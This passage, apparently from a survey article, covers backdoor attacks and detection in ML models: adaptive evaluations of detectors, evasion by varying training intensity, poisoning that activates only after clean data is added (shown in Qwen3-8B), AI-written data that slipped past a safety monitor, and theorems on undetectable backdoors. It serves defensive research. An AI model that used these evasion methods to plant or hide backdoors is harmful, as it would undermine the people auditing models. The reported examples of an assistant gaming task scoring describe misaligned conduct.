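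Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Yet they write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", which conflicts with their count. The count is probably more reliable, because it comes from a paper-by-paper record and agrees with the separate figures for the two kinds of conference. It leaves about 77 papers that considered no adaptive attacker, and it does not show how thoroughly the other 106 or so considered one.

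### Two tests by a defence's own designers

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for training a model on untrusted data. The defender starts with ten trusted pictures per class and sorts the rest into a clean pool and a suspect pool. "Adaptively" refers to how the defence updates this sorting, not to the attacker. The model learns from the labels in the clean pool but ignores those in the suspect pool, so it can still use the suspect pictures without learning a backdoor, such as that a sticker means "speed limit".

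The last stage sorts pictures by how fast the model learns them. A temporary copy of the model trains briefly on all the pictures. Its error drops quickly on poisoned pictures, because a trigger is easy to learn, and slowly on difficult clean ones. Pictures with the smallest drop join the clean pool. Against six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

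In the adaptive test, the attacker could see the whole dataset and knew the model's architecture, but did not control training. The researchers trained a clean model in advance and used it to design a trigger intended to make the images containing it about as slow to learn as clean ones. The backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% without the defence and 1.4% with it.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because a trigger designed on one clean model transfers poorly to another. If so, the result is as much evidence of a weak attack as of a strong defence. The real model and the two pools change throughout training. An attacker who knows the defence could run the whole process on a copy of the data and design the trigger against that run, which is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues recommend. The attack also targeted only the final stage, although the two earlier stages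 determine which pictures are first treated as clean.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers put poisoned pictures among the 100 trusted ones. With three poisoned pictures, the ASR stayed at or below 4.1% for all four attacks. With four, it rose to 99.9% for a blended pattern and 98.9% for a clean-label attack. The defence can therefore look very strong or very weak, depending on whether an attacker can get four poisoned pictures into the trusted set.

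In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) built DRMGuard, a detector for models that output numbers instead of classes, such as the direction in which a driver is looking. They noticed that pictures with the trigger produce internal representations that point in nearly the same direction, while those of clean pictures are spread out. In all the backdoored models they measured, the variance of these angles for triggered pictures was less than a tenth of the variance for clean ones. DRMGuard searches for a change to the pictures that produces this pattern and makes the model give the same output for every picture. It flags the model if a small change is enough.

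For the adaptive test, Du and colleagues added the penalty |1 − r| to the attacker's training objective, with a weight of 0.02, and trained ten backdoored models. DRMGuard's accuracy was 95%, the same as against the ordinary attack. The attack became less precise, with the average distance between the model's output and the attacker's target rising from 1.51 to 5.71. The researchers took this as evidence that the concentrated angles are essential to the backdoor.

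That may be right, but the test used only one penalty weight. A larger weight might have ruined the backdoor, or it might have hidden it while keeping it effective enough for an attacker. The backdoor still partly works at an error of 5.71, since the error was between 15 and 17 in models that DRMGuard had repaired. The penalty also acts on the angles, while DRMGuard's alarm depends on how much a picture has to change, so a tester would want to attack that quantity directly too.

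The test was also limited to ten models. Even if DRMGuard caught all ten, its true catch rate against this attack could be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also used the dataset on which DRMGuard had done well. On another set of gaze pictures, DRMGuard was only 70% accurate against an ordinary attacker, so an adaptive one had less room to make things worse.

### Training the backdoor harder or more gently

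An attacker may not need a penalty term to evade detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) changed only how intensely they trained a model on the poisoned data. Most public test collections use ordinary training settings, which people choose because they are fast and make the backdoor strong. An attacker has no reason to keep to those settings, because they train the model only once and need a backdoor that works just well enough.

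The researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, which they trained to classify either the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They used three levels of training:

- Moderate training had a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the ASR reached 70%.
- Conservative training had a poisoning rate of 0.5%, took smaller steps and stopped at the same point.
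- Aggressive training kept the 3% rate but took larger steps and continued long after the model had learned the trigger.

All of these models would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, because their clean accuracy was within 2 points of a clean model's. Their attack success rate was at least 74%.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion to search for words that push a model towards one answer. The third is a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes a whole model as its input. It learned from simple statistics of the weights in each layer of 100 example models, half of them backdoored. On 140 models from a TrojAI competition, the three detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored ones.

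The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers. The last column averages the lowest of the three rates for each trigger, because an attacker who knows the detector can choose the training that makes detection least likely.

| Task and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 | 43 |
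| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 | 33 |
| Hate speech, meta-classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews, DBS | 60 | 37 | 24 | 19 |
| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 2 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Film reviews, meta-classifier | 50 | 73 | 33 | 24 |

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, but the effect was sometimes reversed. On film reviews with a rare-word trigger, PICCOLO caught 5% of moderately trained models but 93% of aggressively trained ones. An attacker who picked a setting blindly could therefore make the backdoor easier to detect, but one who could run PICCOLO would see this and choose a different setting.

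Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still move towards the trigger, but the model responds to it only weakly. In the case Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that found the trigger would probably reject it. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and almost nothing near it, so the gradient gives the search no direction. The defence with the jumpy output hid gradients from attackers in much the same way.

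The meta-classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further than those of any model it was trained on. It often worked on conservatively trained models, whose weights move less. On hate speech, DBS still detected at least 90% of models with a rare-word trigger at every training intensity, probably because a single unusual word is easy to recover.

The problem also occurred with another model and another kind of poisoning. For Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model that generates text, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 77% to 17% with conservative training and to 7% with aggressive training. With clean-label poisoning of the hate-speech data, aggressive training reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate from 70% to 0% and also reduced DBS's to 0%.

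These rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how lowering the thresholds to compensate would affect false alarms. Yan and colleagues suggest training the meta-classifier on models from a wider range of intensities and making the trigger search explore more. Both seem sensible, but a detector changed in this way would need a new adaptive test. Most earlier evasive backdoors used penalty terms like the one above. This attack was much cruder, so the last column of the table probably still makes the detectors look better than they are.

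### Poisoned data that looks harmless on its own

A defender who inspects training data also has to consider what other data the attacker's data will be mixed with. The defender can train a small test model on a supplier's file and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can miss a backdoor that appears only after someone adds clean data.

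Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network classified only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they carried the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

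In the first training set, every 0 had a patch and the label 7, so the network could ignore the patch and learn to label every 0 as a 7. The clean 0s ruled this out, because only the patch then predicted the wrong label.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, and a small invented example shows how it works. Let a be the weight that training gives to the task and b the weight it gives to the trigger, and let the task be a signal three times as strong. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

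3a + b = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy 3a + b = 1. Training usually leads to small weights, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The trigger alone then produces only a tenth of the behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so they add the condition 3a = 0. This makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full behaviour.

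The researchers found the same pattern in language models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists for other users added to the training data, it answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In a test with a more worrying trait, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of its tasks under an instruction that invited it to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under a normal instruction.

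The effect required clean data that resembled the poisoned data in task and format, and unrelated data weakened the backdoor. In the German experiment, it also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Ordinary backdoor attacks usually include the contrast already. The *BadNets* sign network, for example, was trained on many stop signs without a sticker. The finding matters most for people who audit a dataset in isolation. They would have to test it together with the kind of data the final model will be trained on, which they may not know.

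Screening each example does not guarantee that training data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. Tramèr and colleagues had good reason to say in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Now that AI models can carry out parts of this research, both testers and attackers can make many more attempts.

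### Replacing the search with a proof

The main alternative is to prove that a detector catches every backdoor of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first detector with such a guarantee. It works on image classifiers, even when the attacker controls the entire training process.

CBD uses the fact that a practical trigger has to withstand some noise, since a camera never takes the same picture twice. If noisy copies of a triggered picture still produce the target, and the trigger changes the picture only slightly, then some noisy copies of the untriggered picture should produce the target as well. CBD measures this in four steps:

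1. Take one correctly classified picture from each class.
2. Add random noise to each picture many times (1,024 in the experiments) and record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over all the pictures, and take the largest average as the model's score.
4. Compare the score with those of clean "shadow" models, which the defender trains on a small set of trusted pictures.

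A model with four classes has a score of 0.25 if moderate noise never changes its answer, because each class has an average share of 0.25. If a backdoored model's target is class 4, and 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes end up in class 4, the average share for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

The guarantee depends on two properties of the trigger. Let Δ be the size of the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the sampled pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies that still produce the target when the trigger is present. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the alarm threshold is s, CBD is certain to catch the backdoor when

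Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the trigger is certain to raise an alarm if its size is below about 1.5. If the trigger is less robust, with π = 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.8. For comparison, a square of 3 by 3 pixels that shifts every colour value by half its range has a size of 2.6, so even a small sticker can fall outside the guarantee.

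Knowing about CBD does not help an adaptive attacker whose trigger meets this condition. To avoid guaranteed detection, the attacker has to make the trigger larger or less robust to noise, or use several triggers or targets, which the proof does not cover. The defender cannot check the condition directly, because Δ and π describe a trigger they have never seen. If CBD detects nothing, the defender can rule out a single small, robust trigger but cannot conclude that the model is clean.

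Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. The first column of figures below is the share of backdoors that met the condition, and the second is the share that CBD caught in practice. These are the best results over a range of settings.

| Dataset | Guaranteed | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
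| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

CBD caught every backdoor that met the condition, as the proof requires. The guarantee covered much less for more familiar triggers. With traffic signs, CBD caught 90% of models with a *BadNets* patch, but the guarantee covered only 15% of them. The researchers attribute the low coverage to the size of the patch.

More coverage can also mean more false alarms. The shadow models learn from few pictures, and some have unusually high scores that push the threshold up. CBD's user can discard a share β of the highest ones. With many shadow models and the usual 5% significance level, the proven limit on the false-alarm rate is then close to 0.05 + 0.95β, which is 5% if the user discards none and 24% if they discard a fifth. On CIFAR-10, this made a large difference:

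| CIFAR-10 models | None discarded: caught (guaranteed) | A fifth discarded: caught (guaranteed) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50% (5%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard | 100% (90%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 45% (30%) | 60% (40%) |
| Clean models flagged | 0% | 25% |

The limit on false alarms also assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models. This was true on all four datasets, but a user with a single model to check cannot confirm it for their own case.

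Training the shadow models is the most demanding part of CBD. The researchers used 100 of them for most datasets, each trained on 5,000 trusted images. Using ten often worked almost as well, although on SVHN the share of patch backdoors that CBD caught fell from 95% to 75%.

WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warp of the picture, escapes CBD because its trigger stops working when noise is added. Xiang and colleagues argue that noise can therefore be used to disable it. When they took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each incoming picture, WaNet's attack success rate fell quickly, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Processing that many copies could be too slow for a moving car.

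The CBD paper suggests that certified detection could complement certified training methods, which prevent a model from learning the trigger but work only if the defender controls training. Together, the two might eventually cover every attack, because any backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. CBD's guarantee does not yet cover large, robust triggers, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

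### What a convincing test would contain

Most detectors have no proof that they resist evasion, so the evidence has to come from a thorough search for attacks that evade them. A convincing evaluation would state the attacker's limits before giving results, including whether the attacker can access the defender's trusted samples and what other data the model will train on. It would also fix the detector's threshold in advance and measure false alarms at that threshold on new clean models, since a detector can catch any adaptive attack by flagging everything.

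The attack should target the detector's final decision and include every stage of the defence. It makes sense to start with the simplest attack and add complexity only if that fails. The tester should check that the penalty lowers the detector's statistic, because an attack that never lowers it does not test the defence. If it does, the next step is to vary the penalty weight, training intensity and starting point, and to try a gradient-free search in case the gradients are misleading.

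Evaluations should report how the catch rate changes as the attacker accepts a weaker backdoor. A detector is still valuable if attackers can evade it only by cutting their attack success rate from 99% to 20%, but a catch rate measured at one backdoor strength cannot show this. Evaluations should also give the worst result as well as the average, and include ordinary attacks, because Abad and colleagues found that defences that withstand difficult attacks sometimes fail against simple ones.

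To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 95% of the backdoors from one adaptive attack, a tester would need to run it on 59 models backdoored by that attack, and the detector would have to catch all of them.

Finally, someone other than the designers should try to break the defence, because designers have little reason to keep looking for attacks once their detector passes its tests. People who kept looking broke the thirteen defences. The outside testers will need the defence's code, its trained models and a record of the attacks that failed, so that they can continue from where the designers stopped.

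## What theory says can and cannot be detected

The CBD guarantee covers one narrow kind of backdoor. Other theorems address whether any possible detector could catch every backdoor. The results range from proofs that this is impossible to proofs that it is no harder than planting the backdoor, because the theorems make different assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do.

### Computational indistinguishability

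In a thought experiment, a coin toss decides whether an honest trainer or an attacker produces a model, and an examiner who receives the trained model has to say which. Guessing is right half the time. The two ways of training are computationally indistinguishable if no examiner with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better.

"Realistic" means polynomial time, meaning that the examiner's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. An examiner with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible secret key. Encryption relies on the same gap, since a search through every key would find the right one but would take too long for anyone to finish.

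Unless noted otherwise, the impossibility results below are conditional. They show that anyone with a working detector could use it to solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve, but cryptographers cannot prove outright that such problems are hard. Most of the conditions are assumptions that everyday encryption also needs.

### Signatures and random features

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor's owner can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly, yet no efficient examiner can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. They proved one theorem for examiners with black-box access and another for those with white-box access.

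The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. A secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many others. In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the ordinary classifier and overrides it when the input contains a valid signature.

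The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so an examiner who found such an input would have forged a signature. The proof holds for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

No efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, whether the defender can only query the model or also has its weights, so trigger inversion must fail. But the construction does not hide the signature check itself. A defender who inspects the weights might recognise the check and conclude that the model has a backdoor, without being able to activate it.

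The white-box theorem closes that gap for a much smaller class of models, those trained on random features. Such a model has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights from a bell curve, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction built in. Anyone who knows that direction can reverse the model's answer.

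Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so inspecting the data cannot reveal the backdoor. Detecting it with spectral signatures would require solving a lattice problem.

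The theorem does not apply to most networks in use, because all their layers are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether this backdoor would survive further training. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more serious weakness. An outsider without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor's owner gains little from it.

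### Deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, if the trainer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

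The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient examiner can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This hides the backdoor's mechanism, and because clean models are obfuscated too, obfuscation is not evidence of tampering. People who see triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones, as they can with the random-features backdoor. For language models, the theorem also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, since an attacker cannot alter a word as imperceptibly as a pixel.

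Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. Their backdoored models are also indistinguishable only from clean models that have been obfuscated, so an obfuscated model would stand out in a repository of ordinary ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues needed no obfuscation and placed no limit on the examiner's computing time. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

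- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

If n inputs are compressed to m numbers, the backdoored and honest models then have a total variation distance of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training procedures give to any outcome. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, it is about 0.1, so even an examiner with unlimited time could tell the models apart correctly at most about 55% of the time. The researchers also found an efficient test with an edge of roughly that size, so the bound is nearly tight.

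This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one that the model treats as almost identical, whereas a sticker trigger makes a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no outsider can efficiently find a pair that the model treats as even nearly as similar. Honestly trained models contain such pairs too, but the attacker knows where one is. Unlimited computing time hardly helps an examiner because the backdoor consists mainly of the trainer's knowledge and leaves almost no trace in the model.

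### A game in which the defender sees the input

A car already on the road has something that a model scanner lacks, the incoming picture. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest classifier f from some class of functions.
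2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole classifier but has no clean copy for comparison.

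The random choice of trigger is essential. Consider functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, they could choose the function that outputs 1 only on x*, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to a random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function of this kind and an unrelated input, and could only guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the game is easier for the defender than detection is in practice.

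The result depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which theorists measure by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might consist of functions that label a number 1 if it lies inside some interval and 0 otherwise. An interval can contain both 2 and 5, neither, only 2 or only 5, so these functions can label the two numbers in all four possible ways. But no interval can contain 2 and 8 without also containing 5, and the same limit applies to any three numbers, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

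For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d and becomes hopeless as ε grows well beyond it.

The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect classifier, learns a new function from the sample, and applies it to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect classifier. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that at least four in five samples contain no input on which f and f* differ. The new functions therefore mostly behave like f, even if the defender was given f*.

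The proof gives a failure rate of about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs whose answers the backdoor changes. For intervals, which have a VC dimension of 2, and a backdoor that changes one answer in 1,000, the failure rate is about 3%. Rare triggers are easier to catch in this game because they contaminate fewer samples. But the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

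The class of functions matters even more when the defender is limited to a realistic amount of computing time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the voting strategy becomes efficient too. But some classes are much harder to defend. Boolean circuits of polynomial size can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a given length. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class.

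Decision trees of limited size have a faster defence that involves no learning. An input passes through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 20 receives about one input in a million. The defender only has to check how deep the input's leaf is.

A trigger input reaches a leaf at depth k in the honest tree and a leaf at depth k* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. If the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion (about 2^−40), the two depths must add up to at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is at depth 20 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches that depth less than 0.1% of the time, so a deep leaf is strong evidence of a trigger.

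This defence is what Christiano and colleagues call mechanistic, because it looks at how the model reaches its answer. They consider such defences promising but have few examples. They also know of no natural class of functions that an efficient defender can protect but an efficient learner cannot learn. Ordinary neural networks can represent obfuscated circuits, so the negative result applies to them in the worst case, although normal training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

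### Detection as a statistical test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves, as its main theorem, that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean and backdoor data on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even when the defender has the full training set and knows the exact probability distribution of clean data, and the attacker has replaced part of the data with examples from a very different distribution.

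When there are K possible examples, a detector can have a worst-case error rate of α only if the training set contains at least roughly

√(βK ln(1/2α))

examples, where β is the overlap allowed between the clean and backdoor distributions. The paper works out the minimum for an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about 10 examples. For Adult, a table of census records, it is about a billion, and for CIFAR-10 it is 10^3697. The real CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. A model scanner has even less information, so it cannot beat these limits.

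The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible pictures, and backdoor data over a random thousandth of them. Almost every picture in the training set then appears only once, and a detector has no evidence to use until pictures start to repeat. Detection becomes manageable when there are very few possible examples. By the paper's companion theorem, if there are only ten possible examples and the attacker has altered 10% of the data, about 26,500 examples are enough for a 10% error rate.

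Pixels in real photographs are far from evenly distributed, and the theorem lets the attacker choose the clean data as well as the backdoor. It therefore doesn't rule out a detector that makes assumptions about road pictures or likely triggers. But it shows that a detector needs some such assumption, so poor design is not the only reason Neural Cleanse and STRIP rely on particular kinds of trigger.

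*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a data source was once clean and an attacker then poisons it effectively, someone who holds the data can detect the change with a probability better than guessing. The test runs in polynomial time and works however much computing power the attacker has. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which allows a tiny edge over guessing when the data come from a finite set, as digital pictures do. The new theorem guarantees no more than such an edge, and only for poisoning that works. In experiments on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the test's error rates were far better than its guarantee and close to those of the best existing method.

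### When the attacker controls only the labels

The attackers in the undetectability theorems can edit the model or choose its random numbers. The attacker in the original sticker experiment needed only pictures with wrong labels. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited in this way cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but computationally infeasible to reconstruct.

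Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D and labels them according to V, which gives a sample S. Nothing else in the training depends on V, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers. Let B(M, x) = 1 if the backdoor in model M activates on input x. Suppose the trained model misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates wrongly on a share ε₀ of the others. The lemma states that

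h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then an efficient learner for V, with an error rate of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

The proof has three steps:

1. Training the model and checking whether its backdoor activates are both efficient, so computing h is efficient.
2. The only information about V that reaches h is the labelled sample S. A procedure that turns labelled examples into a prediction is, by definition, a learner.
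3. h is wrong exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or activates without one. Its error rate is ε₁P[V(x) = 1] + ε₀P[V(x) = 0], a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of the two.

If the backdoor activates on 98% of triggered inputs and 1% of others, h is wrong at most 2% of the time.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

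Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples. The defender trained a model to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's procedure. The table gives their accuracy with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.50.

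| Model | Easy rule: attacker / defender | Hard rule: attacker / defender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.50 |

Both sides started at chance with ten triggers and improved together on the easy rule, but neither improved on the hard rule at any sample size. The attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples of the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning anything that applied to new lists. Sixteen secret numbers are too few for cryptographic security, and a specialised algorithm might recover them. The experiment therefore shows a limit of ordinary training, while the lemma covers all efficient methods.

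Another test required between one and ten secret strings to appear together. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy, never more than one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 for the attack based on sentence structure, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style and 0.90 and 0.88 for word statistics.

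The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule when the defender has labelled examples of triggers. A carmaker scanning a sign classifier has no such examples. It might get some from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour or from an accident investigation, but by then it would already suspect a backdoor. In the test with secret strings, Kaneko also let the defender search for likely triggers with PICCOLO and label them by watching the model. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as using correct labels. With three to eight it needed more examples, and with ten it failed in most runs.

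The lemma also leaves out some poisoning attacks. If an attacker designs the training pictures around a secret, as some clean-label attacks might, both the pictures and the labels contain information about the rule.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

| Result | How the backdoor enters | What the defender has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Changes to the model itself | Answers to queries | Undetectable in realistic time |
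| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Undetectable in realistic time |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Changes to the model, then obfuscation | Weights | Undetectable in realistic time |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Weights and unlimited time | Almost undetectable |
| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker picks the function, chance picks the trigger | The model and one input | Depends on the class of functions |
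| *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* | Training data | Training data and the exact clean distribution | No detector works for all data and backdoors |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Training data | A data source that was once clean | Better than guessing |
| Kaneko | Labels of training data | Weights and labelled triggers | Reconstructing the rule needs no more examples than installing it |

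An attacker who writes directly into the weights can install a rule that no efficient algorithm could learn from examples. If the attacker can only supply labels, training has to learn the rule, so a defender with the same examples can learn it too. Kaneko's theorem is therefore consistent with the negative result for circuits, where the attacker chooses the function directly.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on what the defender knows. The random-features backdoor is undetectable to someone who has only the model and its training data, but one triggered input and its original are enough to reveal the secret trigger. Reconstructing a trigger from such a pair can therefore be easier than detecting the backdoor without one.

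The carmaker's position therefore depends on whom it distrusts. If the vendor is malicious, it controls the weights and the random numbers, and the undetectability theorems apply. If an honest vendor used pictures from untrusted sources, the attacker can tamper only with the data. A buyer can restrict a malicious vendor by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the vendor followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option but warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps little if the buyer relies on the vendor to design the procedure.

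### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that remove any backdoor a model may have, whether or not anyone could detect it. It compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 25 safely, the user picks a random number, say 48, and runs the program on 37 + 48, which gives 85, and on 25 − 48, which wraps round to 77. Running it on 85 + 77 then gives 62, the correct answer. The program never receives 37 + 25 as an input, so an error planted on that input has no effect. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and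 taking the most common answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

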